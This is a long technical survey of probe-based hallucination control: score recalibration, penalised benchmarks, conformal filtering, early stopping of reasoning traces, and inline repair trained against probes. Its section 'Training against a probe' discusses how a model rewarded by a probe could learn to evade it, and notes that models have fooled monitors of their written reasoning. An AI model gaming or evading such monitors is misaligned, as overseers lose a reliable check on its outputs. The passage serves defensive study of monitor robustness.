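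That measurement can go out of date when the questions change. Suppose 20% of spans were false in the data used for calibration, but only 5% are false in a new domain. A score of 0.5 now overstates the risk. If the scores of true spans and of false spans each keep the same distribution, and only the mix changes, there is an exact correction:

logit(new p) = logit(old p) + logit(new error rate) − logit(old error rate)

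Here logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). With these numbers, an old score of 0.5 means a risk of about 0.17, and the risk reaches 0.5 only at an old score of about 0.83.

The condition often fails, because a new domain can also change how the probe scores true and false spans. Borodin and colleagues tested the correction on the score that a speech recognition model gives to ending its output. They retrained that part of six models with different shares of speechless clips, from 10% to 90%. In theory, the score should move by one unit for each unit of change in the log-odds of the mix, but it moved by 1.29 on average and varied considerably between models. A related method, which predicts the best setting from the scores alone, worked well on one speech model and nearly as well on another, but failed on both translation models tested. These models are quite different from chatbots with probes, but the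 lesson probably carries over. The formula is a reasonable first guess in a new domain, but a fresh labelled sample should replace it as soon as possible.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Most benchmarks set c to zero. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. Under that scoring, Llama-3.3-70B's score on SimpleQA drops from 21.2 to 9.6 when the trigger is on, and the probe gets no credit for preventing 45 wrong answers.

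*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones and divides by the number of questions, which amounts to c = 1. By that measure, the trigger raises Llama-3.3-70B's score on SimpleQA from −33.6 to about 0.2 on a scale of −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong.

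The same site reports a hallucination rate, defined as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with 8%. A model can do well on this measure while answering few questions correctly, if it declines most of the questions it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is more than half, since about 12 of its 21 responses that weren't correct were wrong answers. An operator who tunes a trigger on the hallucination rate alone would get a system that rarely answers.

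A stricter penalty appears in Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They take off four points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. They tested three commercial systems that answer from a collection of documents, on 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Google's system had the highest plain accuracy, 96.8%, but OpenAI's had the highest penalised score, 0.86 against 0.79, because it declined more often and made fewer mistakes. Part of that gap comes from 18 questions whose answers weren't in the documents. The researchers counted any answer to these as wrong, even a true one, and Google's system answered nearly all of them. Without that rule, the gap would shrink from 0.07 to about 0.02. (The researchers work for the company behind the third system, which came last of the three.)

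The test also shows that newer models have the problem too. With no documents and its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% of the questions correctly and about 55% wrongly, for a penalised score of −1.93 per question. With documents, the systems gave wrong answers to only 2–3% of questions, though the researchers had collected a document for each question in advance.

### Measuring the trade in long text

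In a long answer, the system can delete a doubtful claim and keep the rest. Factual precision, the share of the remaining claims that are true, is a natural measure of the result, but on its own it favors shorter answers. An answer cut down to a single true claim gets a perfect score.

Take the earlier example of an answer with 48 true entities and 12 false ones, treat each entity as a claim, and let the trigger delete every claim it flags. At the earlier setting, it catches 70% of the false claims and flags 10% of the true ones. At a lower threshold, suppose it catches 90% and flags 30%. F1@K, a score introduced along with the LongFact questions, combines precision with a target number of true claims, K. Its recall term is the number of true claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and the final score is

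F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Version of the answer | True claims | False claims | Precision | F1@48 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 12 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Higher threshold | 43.2 | 3.6 | 92% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Lower threshold | 33.6 | 1.2 | 97% | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| One safe claim | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Precision rises with each row of the table, but by the last row the answer has lost almost all its content. The lower threshold removes 2.4 more false claims than the higher one, but it also removes 9.6 more true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on K, the number of facts a reader wants. The higher threshold is better for a reader who wants 48 facts, and the lower one for a reader who needs only 20. Choosing K therefore determines how much weight to give lost information, so it should reflect what readers need rather than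 what makes the system look good.

An answer can lose much of its content without getting much shorter, so length is a poor substitute for counting claims. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) put small restrictions on how models could write and then checked which claims from the unrestricted answers remained. Banning bullet points left the answers with 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. The test used only eight prompts and three models, and it counted all claims rather than only true ones.

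Some claims also matter more than others. If someone asks when Elsa Varga was born, a filter that removes the year and keeps Szeged has kept a true claim that doesn't answer the question. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose taking the answers that had enough correct information to answer the question before filtering, and reporting the share that still do afterwards. This separates the damage done by the filter from gaps that were already there. They also report how many answers have anything left, since an empty answer contains no false claims.

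A doubtful claim can be made less specific instead of being deleted. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites work by Goren and colleagues in which this could do better than deletion. "In the early 1900s" still counts as a true claim but tells the reader less than the exact year, and a plain count of true claims wouldn't reflect that loss.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

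Choosing a threshold from costs gives good results on average but promises nothing about any particular error rate. Conformal methods choose it so that a stated share of answers will contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this approach for language models in 2024. With a probe and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 answers, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
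2. For each answer, find the lowest score of any false claim. Keeping only the claims that score below this value would leave the answer entirely true.
3. Sort the 99 values and take the tenth smallest as the threshold.
4. In new answers, delete every claim that scores above the threshold.

If a new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest false score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of lying above the threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim. In general, with n answers and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th largest value. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, prove that the chance of a fully true answer is then at least 1 − α and, if there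 are no ties, less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The proof requires correct labels and exchangeability, which means that the new answer could just as well have been any of the labelled ones. It doesn't require the score to be calibrated or even good, but a poor score makes the filter delete more. The 90% refers to whole answers, averaged over all prompts, with empty answers counted as successes.

Rubashevskii and colleagues recently tested a filter with a target of only 80% on answers from two models across eight topics. It removed between about 79% and 92% of the claims, depending on the topic, including about four-fifths of the correct ones. Answers kept an average of 3.7 to 4.8 claims. The claims were scored with token probabilities, so filtering with a good probe might well keep more.

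The loss grows as the target rises. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that search up to three times before answering, and scored each claim by its similarity to the documents found. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported |
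|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.7% | 62.6% | 86.5% |
| 90% | 63.0% | 40.5% | 92.1% |
| 95% | 51.4% | 28.2% | 97.1% |

Moving from the 80% target to the 95% target removes roughly 8 more unsupported claims and 27 more supported ones per 100 original claims. That is worthwhile only if an unsupported claim does at least about 3.5 times as much harm as a supported claim does good.

On other questions, the stricter target removed more claims without making the remaining ones better supported. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of claims kept fell from 44.7% to 4.4% between the same two targets, while the share of kept claims that were supported fell from 87.1% to 82.1%. The system met its 95% target mainly by returning empty answers, with only 9.7% of its answers retaining any claims.

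The filter is this severe partly because the test was small. Rehman and Yeh had 60 questions for each model and dataset, and set the threshold on 30 of them at a time. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the formula sets the threshold at the most extreme of the 30 values, so a single bad answer determines how much the filter deletes. A larger labelled set would let the threshold follow the target more closely. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled answers, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

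A threshold that meets its target on average can also miss it on some topics. With the 80% target, Rubashevskii and colleagues found that a single threshold for Gemma-3 12B gave fully true answers 88% of the time on movies but only 65% on artworks. They trained a small network to adjust the threshold to each prompt, which brought every topic to between 78% and 82% without removing more claims overall. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an alternative by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to chosen groups of prompts.

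Changes in the data are harder to deal with. When Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered another model's answers, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share fell sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. This fix also required knowing the proportion in advance, because guessing too low left the share well below the target.

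### Why live decisions strain the guarantee

All these methods filter text after it is finished. A probe that acts during generation makes a series of decisions, each of which may affect the next, and this complicates the proof.

Spans within an answer aren't exchangeable, because errors and high scores tend to cluster. For a guarantee about whole answers, 6,000 labelled spans from 100 answers therefore count as only 100 examples. A threshold set on single spans also allows some chance of error on each span, and those chances add up over a long answer.

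Interventions also change the text that follows. Deleting claims from a finished answer doesn't change the remaining claims, so a stricter threshold can only remove more claims. The proof depends on this. But if the system corrects a date in the middle of a sentence, the model continues from the new date and may write claims that appear in none of the labelled answers. A stricter threshold could then lead to a new false claim. Labelling answers written with the intervention on helps, but each threshold produces different answers, so changing the threshold would mean labelling again.

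Halting avoids this difficulty because the text before the stop is the same as it would have been without the trigger. A builder can record the highest token score in each of 99 fully correct answers and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. A new correct answer from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of being stopped. This figure already accounts for the repeated checks, because the threshold is based on the highest score in each whole answer. The method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the trigger will catch any given share of errors.

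Another approach is to divide the allowed error among the decisions. Rehman and Yeh cite a method by Zhou and colleagues that does this across the turns of a reasoning process and stops when it has enough. But splitting 5% evenly over ten decisions leaves 0.5% for each, and the conformal formula then requires at least 199 labelled examples per decision.

Statistical tests designed for continuous checking keep a running total of evidence and limit the chance that it ever crosses a threshold by mistake, however often it is checked. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) uses one to decide when a model has written enough. This shortened outputs by 22–28% compared with simpler stopping rules. But the test only guarantees that the model is unlikely to stop before it has given enough information, as measured against a stripped-down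 version of the prompt. Between 13% and 23% of the outputs that scored highly on this measure still gave a wrong answer.

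## Stopping a long chain of reasoning early

Stopping a chain of reasoning early can be much less wasteful than stopping a biography, because the reader usually wants only the final answer. A biography stopped because of one wrong date loses all the true facts around it, but if a model is going to get a geometry problem wrong, stopping it early loses nothing the reader needed and saves the remaining tokens.

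It is hard to tell early that a trace, the reasoning a model writes in one attempt, will end in a wrong answer. Models often recover from a false step, so a probe that flags false statements would stop many traces that were going to succeed. A trace can also fail when every step is true but the approach leads nowhere. To stop failing traces, a system therefore needs a probe that predicts whether the final answer will be right.

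### When to decide

A system that decides whether to attempt a question before the model starts writing uses no tokens on the questions it refuses. Davidov and colleagues cite work by Afzal and colleagues in which probes predicted success from the prompt alone with 60–76% accuracy. But a model that samples its tokens at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, even though the prompt is the same.

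Deciding after the model finishes uses all the evidence but saves no tokens. A system can instead check while the model writes, either once at a fixed position, such as the 100th token, or at every token, stopping when success becomes too unlikely. Davidov and colleagues analyse checking at every token.

### The value-threshold rule

Their framework treats abstention as an extra action the model can take at any token. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. The reward r represents the value of the fallback, which could be giving no answer or passing the problem to a person or a stronger model.

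This rescales the earlier calculation, in which a wrong answer has a penalty of c. Adding c to each payoff and dividing by 1 + c gives r = c/(1 + c), so c = 4 corresponds to r = 0.8.

The value V of a prefix (the trace up to some point) is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model carries on to the end. A high value means the answer is probably right, which is the opposite of what a high probe score has meant so far. The rule is to stop as soon as V < r.

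To see where the rule comes from, suppose the system stops at a given prefix with probability q, and let C be what continuing is worth. The expected reward is

q × r + (1 − q) × C

This is linear in q, so the best choice is always to stop for certain or to continue for certain, and stopping is better when C < r. But C depends on what the system will do later, including whether it will stop, which is what the rule is meant to decide. Davidov and colleagues therefore use V instead of C. This makes the rule easy to estimate, but V leaves out the option to abstain later, so the system can stop too soon.

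If r = 0.3 and a trace's value is 0.55 at the first check, 0.42 at the second and 0.28 at the third, the system continues after the first two checks and stops at the third. Stopping raises its expected reward from 0.28 to 0.30. The gain is small because the rule acts just after the value drops below r. Stopping also gives up the correct answers that 28 of every 100 such traces would have reached.

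With perfect knowledge of V, the rule can't do worse on average than never abstaining. If J is the average reward, the difference is

J(rule) − J(never abstain) = E[(r − V when stopped) × (1 if stopped, 0 if not)]

The system stops only when V is below r, so stopping never lowers a trace's value, and the rule is strictly better than never stopping early if it ever stops. It also can't do worse than refusing every question, because stopped traces earn exactly r and the others had a value of at least r at every check.

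The gain from stopping a trace partway through also has an upper limit, which is the last one-token drop in value, because the value was still at least r one token earlier. Suppose r = 0.3, the value never changes by more than 0.05 per token, and the system stops 10% of traces at the prompt and another 30% later. The average reward can then rise by at most 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.045.

### The option value of waiting

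In a second version of the example, the trace can recover. The value at the third check is still 0.28, but the model is about to review its work. There is a 25% chance that it finds a mistake, which would raise the value to 0.70, and a 75% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the value to 0.14. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.28, as it must be.

| What the system does at 0.28 | Expected reward |
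|---|---|
| Never stops | 0.28 |
| Stops now | 0.30 |
| Waits for the fourth check, then stops if the value is below 0.3 | 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40 |

A system that decides only at the fourth check therefore beats the rule by 0.10. Davidov and colleagues' comparison with fixed-position decisions includes a term for such cases:

J(rule) ≥ J(fixed) − E[(V at the fixed position − r)⁺ × (1 if the rule stopped earlier, 0 if not)]

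The ⁺ means that negative amounts count as zero. The researchers call the subtracted term the expected recovery surplus. In the example it is 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.10, which equals the gap between the two systems.

The surplus is zero if the fixed decision comes at the prompt, because the rule can't stop any earlier. So, given a perfect V, the rule always does at least as well as deciding from the prompt. The surplus is also zero if a trace that falls below r never climbs back above it by the fixed position, which is a strong assumption for models that check their own work.

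The same argument applies at the end of the trace. A system that reads the whole solution before deciding whether to withhold it will do at least as well as one that stops early, given an equally good predictor, because waiting keeps both options open. The reason to stop early is to save tokens, which the reward in this framework doesn't count. The researchers prove that their rule is optimal for a model that always takes the best available path, but such a model has no recoveries to wait for.

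How long the model should wait before stopping depends on how many tokens a correct answer is worth. If it is worth 10,000 tokens, the extra 0.10 in the example justifies up to 1,000 more tokens. If the model needs 3,000 tokens to check its work, it should stop at 0.28 after all.

### Which way to move r

Davidov and colleagues say that a lower r gives higher selective accuracy, while a higher r saves more computation. The first claim conflicts with the stopping rule. A trace whose lowest value is 0.35 runs to the end when r = 0.3 but stops when r = 0.5, so lowering r leads to fewer abstentions. With r close to zero, the system answers nearly everything at the model's ordinary accuracy.

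The proofs support this. If α is the abstention rate and S is selective accuracy, the average reward is αr + (1 − α)S. The rule guarantees an average reward of at least r, so S must also be at least r, and raising r raises this guaranteed minimum. Selective accuracy needn't rise at every step, because some traces stopped by a higher r would have recovered, but in the paper's experiments it rises with the abstention rate. An operator who wants fewer wrong answers can raise r, but this also loses more correct answers, as the paper's appendix acknowledges.

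### Training a probe to estimate the value

The probe is a two-layer network that reads the hidden state at the model's last layer and adds about 10,000 parameters. The researchers train it by having the model solve many problems and checking the final answers. Every token of a solution gets the same label, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if wrong. Nobody has to mark individual errors, so these labels take far less work to produce than labels for names and dates in long answers.

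It may seem odd to label the first token of a failed solution "wrong", but this is what makes the probe learn V. Suppose solutions that begin in a certain way succeed with probability p, and the probe outputs v. The average training loss for that beginning is

−p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v)

which is lowest at v = p. A network flexible enough to represent the true values, with enough data, would therefore learn them.

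In practice the probe's values are not well calibrated, so the researchers choose an abstention rate first. They run the probe on held-out problems, record the lowest value in each trace, and set the threshold so that the desired share of traces falls below it. On new problems from the same source, the actual abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. The method works even if the values are too high or too low, as long as their order is right. An operator who starts from a known r still needs calibrated values.

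### What the rule achieves

Davidov and colleagues tested Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). They compared the rule with three methods that decide once: a similar probe, a prompt asking the model whether it can answer correctly, and a version of the model fine-tuned to abstain. Each made its decision either at the prompt or at a fixed token. With 90% abstention, selective accuracy on OlympiadBench was as follows:

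| Method | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 16% | 43% |
| Best method at the prompt | 34% | 69% |
| Best method at token 100 | 33% | 75% |
| Value threshold at every token | 64% | 91% |

These large gains come from answering only one problem in ten. Out of 100 problems, Qwen2.5 gets 9.1 right and 0.9 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when it answers everything. It loses 79% of its correct answers. By the measure used for short questions, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Phi-3, which had fewer correct answers to lose, the threshold is 0.12.

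At low abstention rates there is much less to gain on hard problems. Even if the system stopped 10% of traces and all of them were failures, accuracy would rise only from 16% to 18% for Phi-3 and from 43% to 48% for Qwen2.5. On GSM8K, where the models start at 87% and 88%, abstaining on 10% of problems raised selective accuracy to about 92%, so roughly half of the stopped traces would have ended in a correct answer.

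Stopping at the prompt saves every token of a refused answer, so it is a natural baseline for savings. The value-threshold rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as a probe at the prompt at 10% abstention, and 92–95% as many at 90% abstention. On average, it stopped traces less than halfway through at 10% abstention and within the first 15% at 90%.

Much of the value-threshold rule's accuracy gain seems more likely to come from checking the surviving traces almost to the last token than from predicting failure early. With 70% abstention on GSM8K, the rule reached 97.5% accuracy for Phi-3 and 99.0% for Qwen2.5, and at 60–80% abstention half of its stops came within the first 9 to 14 tokens. If so few tokens were enough to predict failure, the methods that decide at token 20 should have done better. At 70% abstention, the best of them reached only 87.1% and 88.5%, almost the same as never abstaining.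 A single check of the finished solution might reach accuracy similar to the rule's, but it would save no computation. The researchers' baselines don't include such a check, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy is lost by stopping early.

The probe did transfer well between datasets. When trained on GSM8K, it did nearly as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. But both models are small, and neither was trained to write the long, self-correcting reasoning of newer models, where recoveries should matter more.

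### Stopping because the answer is already right

A system can also stop when the model has probably reached the right answer, since reasoning models often keep checking a correct answer or trying other methods. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise when the model's answer is correct. They split each reasoning trace where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" showed the model changing course, and had another model find the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of each part to estimate the chance that the answer just given is correct. If the estimate is high enough, the system stops and returns that answer.

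On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters scored 88.6% when it ran to the end. Stopping once the probe score reached 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%. A threshold of 0.8 scored 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of answers scored about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens. The researchers measured this by cutting short reasoning traces that were already complete, so a live system would need a way to detect when the model has given an intermediate answer.

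The right threshold depends on the problems. The probe was well calibrated on problems like those it was trained on, with an average gap of about 0.03 between its scores and the actual share correct. On harder competition problems the gap grew to 0.28, so a score of 0.85 no longer reliably meant an 85% chance of a correct answer.

This probe estimates whether the answer would be right if the model stopped now, while V is the chance of being right if the model continues. Early in a hard problem, the probe's score can be near zero while V is high. Abstaining because of a low score would therefore stop many good traces before they finish.

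*Conformal Thinking* (2026) combines the two kinds of stopping. It uses an upper threshold to stop when the model probably has the answer and a lower one to stop when it probably won't get there, and lets the model continue in between. It sets both thresholds to keep the risk of a wrong decision within a chosen limit.

Stopping at a right answer may raise accuracy, because models sometimes reach one and then change it. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a correct solution at some point. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), reasoning beyond 12,000 tokens lowered accuracy on average. Accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens on easy problems but kept improving up to about 8,000 on hard ones, so a fixed limit would suit only some problems.

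### Paying for tokens

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) argue in *OS-Pruner* against using a fixed threshold on current correctness, because it ignores what more reasoning would achieve. For example, suppose two equally common prefixes each have a 10% chance of being right if the model answers now, and each additional token carries a penalty of 0.0001. Continuing from one prefix for 100 tokens always leads to a correct answer, while continuing from the other for 10,000 tokens leads to a wrong one.

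Any threshold on current correctness either stops at both prefixes or continues at both. Stopping at both earns 0.10 on average, and continuing at both earns (0.99 − 1.00)/2 = −0.005. Continuing only at the first earns (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 0.545, more than five times as much as the best threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that examples like this can make the ratio arbitrarily large. A threshold on V would separate these two prefixes, but neither threshold accounts for how many tokens the answer will take.

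Their system learns when to stop by directly maximising accuracy minus a penalty for each token. They cut each training trace after every paragraph, force the model to answer, and grade the answer, which gives a score for stopping at each point. The system learns to predict a probability of stopping from the hidden state, using a linear layer and an adjusted copy of the model's last two layers.

On GSM8K, Ehab and colleagues' system cut a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average trace from 1,219 tokens to 496, while accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.0%. A correctness probe of the same size used 724 tokens and scored 87.5%. On competition problems, where long reasoning is more useful, the system cut only 7% of tokens and lost about a point of accuracy. Its advantage over the correctness probe was less clear for GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model that writes more concisely. Averaged over three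 benchmarks, the system cut 11% of that model's tokens and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while the correctness probe cut 2% and lost 0.5 points.

The penalty per token has to be chosen before training, and *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) points out that this ties what the system learns to that one penalty. An operator who later wants to use more tokens for greater accuracy may need to train the system again.

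Early exit can also save few tokens and lower accuracy on problems unlike those the probe was trained on. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trained a probe on mathematics to detect when a model has settled on its answer. On logic puzzles, exiting at that point saved 6% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

### Can a probe find the faulty step?

A system can stop a trace if it can predict that the trace will fail, but to repair the trace it also needs to know where the reasoning went wrong. So far, probes are much worse at locating errors than at predicting failure.

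*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built for live use. It gives each sentence one score for whether that sentence introduces an error and another for whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. On more than 200,000 steps labelled by Claude 4.5, the first score had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93 across three models. The second score, when its final value was used to judge the whole trace, had AUCs of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.92.

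But at a threshold of 0.5, recall on one of these models was only 31–34% in the first third of a trace, compared with over 80% in the last third. The detector therefore misses most errors when stopping would save the most tokens. The second score also rises quickly after an error and falls slowly after a correction, so a system that halts on it might stop a trace just after the model has corrected its mistake. Lu and colleagues tested only detection and left using the scores to intervene for later work. They also filtered out traces with implausible sudden turnarounds, which may have made recovery look rarer than it is.

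Finding the exact first wrong step is harder still. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) looks for unusual jumps in the hidden states from one step to the next. Its most accurate version needs to know which steps are correct, so it can only show that the hidden states contain a signal. The label-free version found the first error in 34.4% of cases on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, compared with 46.3% for token entropy. The label-free version did much better on some other benchmarks, but when Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one language model and tested it on another, accuracy dropped from about 75% to between 27% and 35%. It also reads the whole trace before scoring any step, so it can't run during generation.

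A model can still correct its first wrong step, so that step may not be the one that matters. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step after which the model could no longer recover. They restarted two Qwen3 reasoning models from many points in each failed trace and measured how often the models still reached the right answer. The largest group of traces was hopeless from the start. Others stayed recoverable to the end, so another attempt might have worked. The rest were recoverable until one specific step.

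The researchers then trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUC was 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77–0.78 of a classifier that used simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. On the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, even at the end of the trace, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the traces lost at one step and about the same share of the hopeless ones, but to only 47% of those that stayed recoverable. At that threshold, the probe would fail to stop most of the traces that most need stopping. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states ranked recoverable traces above those lost at one step, so better training might fix part of this.

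The probes were worse at locating the fatal step. In the smaller model's failed traces, this step typically came about 70% of the way through, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace's length. A probe trained specifically to find the step failed to beat this rule in all ten runs on 2,289 traces. Averaging several probes beat it in one of two set-ups, which suggests that the hidden states hold some information about the location. Subhnil and colleagues think the main problem is that the labels are noisy, because they restarted the model only 4 to 16 times from each point.

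A live probe also can't always identify a fatal step, because whether a step is fatal depends partly on what the model would write next, and the hidden state at that step doesn't fully determine this when the model samples its tokens at random. Probes can predict overall failure much earlier, perhaps because they don't have to find a particular step. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the hidden state after the first step predicted failure with an AUC of 0.787, close to the 0.800 from the full trace. But the test used only 89 traces, and the early signal may partly reflect how hard the problem is.

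Restarting the model many times finds where traces fail, but it takes a lot of computation. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) generated 64 continuations from each tested position and found single tokens at which the chance of success dropped sharply. Deleting such a token and continuing from just before it could restore the model's performance. Testing every token of a 1,000-token trace this way would take up to 64,000 continuations, so the method is better suited to producing training labels than to running while a user waits.

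## Hedging, retracting and correcting in the middle of a long answer

When a model writes a wrong date in a biography, a system can correct the date and let the model continue instead of stopping it. Prasad and colleagues built such a system around Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. The system reduced false claims by 58%, mostly because the model left them out rather than correcting them.

### How a repair gets into the text

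The system first uses the localization and classification probes described earlier, neither of which is linear, to find a doubtful claim. The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer that reads layer 20 of Gemma's 48, and the classification probe uses attention to combine the hidden states at layers 20 and 30 across the whole span.

When a span scores at least 0.7, the system opens a side context, a separate prompt that the reader never sees. This prompt tells the model that it is a fact checker, that a student wrote the answer so far, and that a grader has flagged one claim as possibly false. The model thinks briefly and picks an action. It should maintain the claim only if it is certain the claim is right, and correct it only if it knows the specific correct fact. If it is unsure, it should retract the claim.

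The model then writes a short continuation in the voice of the original answer. For Elsa Varga's birth year, a correction might read "...actually, let me check that. Varga was born in 1911, not 1902", and a retraction might read "...now that I think about it, I'm not sure when Varga was born." The system adds this text after the flagged claim, and the model continues from there. If the model keeps the claim, the system adds nothing.

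The wrong year therefore stays on the page, followed by its repair. This suits streaming, because the system never has to take back words the reader has already seen. The reader does have to wait, though. Repairs averaged about 180 tokens during training, which at 50 tokens per second means a pause of nearly four seconds at each flag. (In the experiments, the model wrote a full answer first. The system then scanned it from the start, inserted a repair at the first flagged claim, and had the model write the rest again.)

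### Rewarding good repairs

Without training, Gemma is bad at repairing its own errors. When given 1.14 million false claims from its own answers, it tried to correct 48%, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections worked, and 73% failed to fix the original error. Retractions worked 69% of the time.

The researchers improved this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write text that earns a high reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, graded about 660,000 repairs, and the researchers trained two further probes to predict its grades from hidden states, one for corrections and one for retractions. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 repairs for each flagged claim, and these reward probes scored them. The researchers estimate that scoring the repairs with Gemini would have cost about $344,000 in search fees over the first 300 steps,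 compared with about $3,800 in computing for the probes.

The reward combined the probe scores with simple checks, which the original Gemma model carried out:

| Repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Vague about what was wrong, mentions "the student", or doesn't do what it announced | 0 |
| Correction as specific as the original claim | Correction probe's score, limited to 0.1–0.95 |
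| Less specific correction | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (retraction probe's score − λ), with the part in brackets limited to 0.1–0.95 |

The penalty λ is there because retracting is easier than correcting, so the model might otherwise retract everything. It changes after each round:

new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If more than 40% of the repairs are retractions, λ rises and retracting pays less.

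After 60 of the 360 training steps, the model resolved 53% of the false claims that the monitoring probes caught, almost all by retraction. At the end, it resolved 52%, nearly a third of them by correction. The later steps replaced some retractions with corrections, which tell the reader more, but didn't increase the share of errors resolved. This suggests that a builder who can't afford the training might get much of the benefit by telling the model to retract and never correct, though the researchers didn't test that.

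### Training against a probe

A model rewarded by a probe might learn to score well on the probe instead of improving. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to work by Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues did their research. It warns that optimising against a tool for reading a model's internals eventually makes the tool worse.

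This could happen if the model learned to write bad repairs that happen to score well, or if it wrote the same repairs as before with different hidden states, so that the probe no longer detected the bad ones. To prevent the second, Prasad and colleagues fed each repair to a frozen copy of the original model and ran the probes on the copy's hidden states. Because the copy never changes, the same text in the same context always gets the same probe score, and the model being trained can raise that score only by writing something different.

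The training method gives some protection too. In its basic form, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in proportion to

(R − average R) × ∇ log π(repair)

where R is the reward, π(repair) is the probability the model gives to the repair, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that probability fastest. R is just a number here, so the update contains no information about how to alter hidden states to fool the probe. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, another LessWrong post, makes this point but warns against relying on it. Models have learned to fool monitors that read their written reasoning, even though no such information passes through those monitors either.

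The model also doesn't seem to have learned to write repairs whose text fools the probe. If it had, its rewards would have risen without better grades from Gemini, but the share of caught errors that Gemini judged resolved rose from 17% to 52%. The reward probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. When they chose the best of 32 repairs, the model resolved 55% of caught errors whether the probes read its own hidden states or those of the frozen copy. An operator can therefore run one model instead of two. But training lasted only 360 steps, which is a fairly short test, and the researchers accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

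### Where the 58% comes from

Ten of the 58 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, in addition to the points from the inline effect and from claims that repairs resolve. The following breakdown for other versions of the system, calculated from the paper's full results, shows how much each part depends on training.

| System | Total fall | Trained model | Inline effect | Claims resolved |
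|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, repairs inserted | 31% | 0 | 26 | 5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, repairs inserted | 39% | −1 | 33 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning, repairs kept separate | 31% | 10 | 0 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning, repairs inserted | 57% | 10 | 35 | 12 |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 repairs | 58% | 10 | 35 | 13 |

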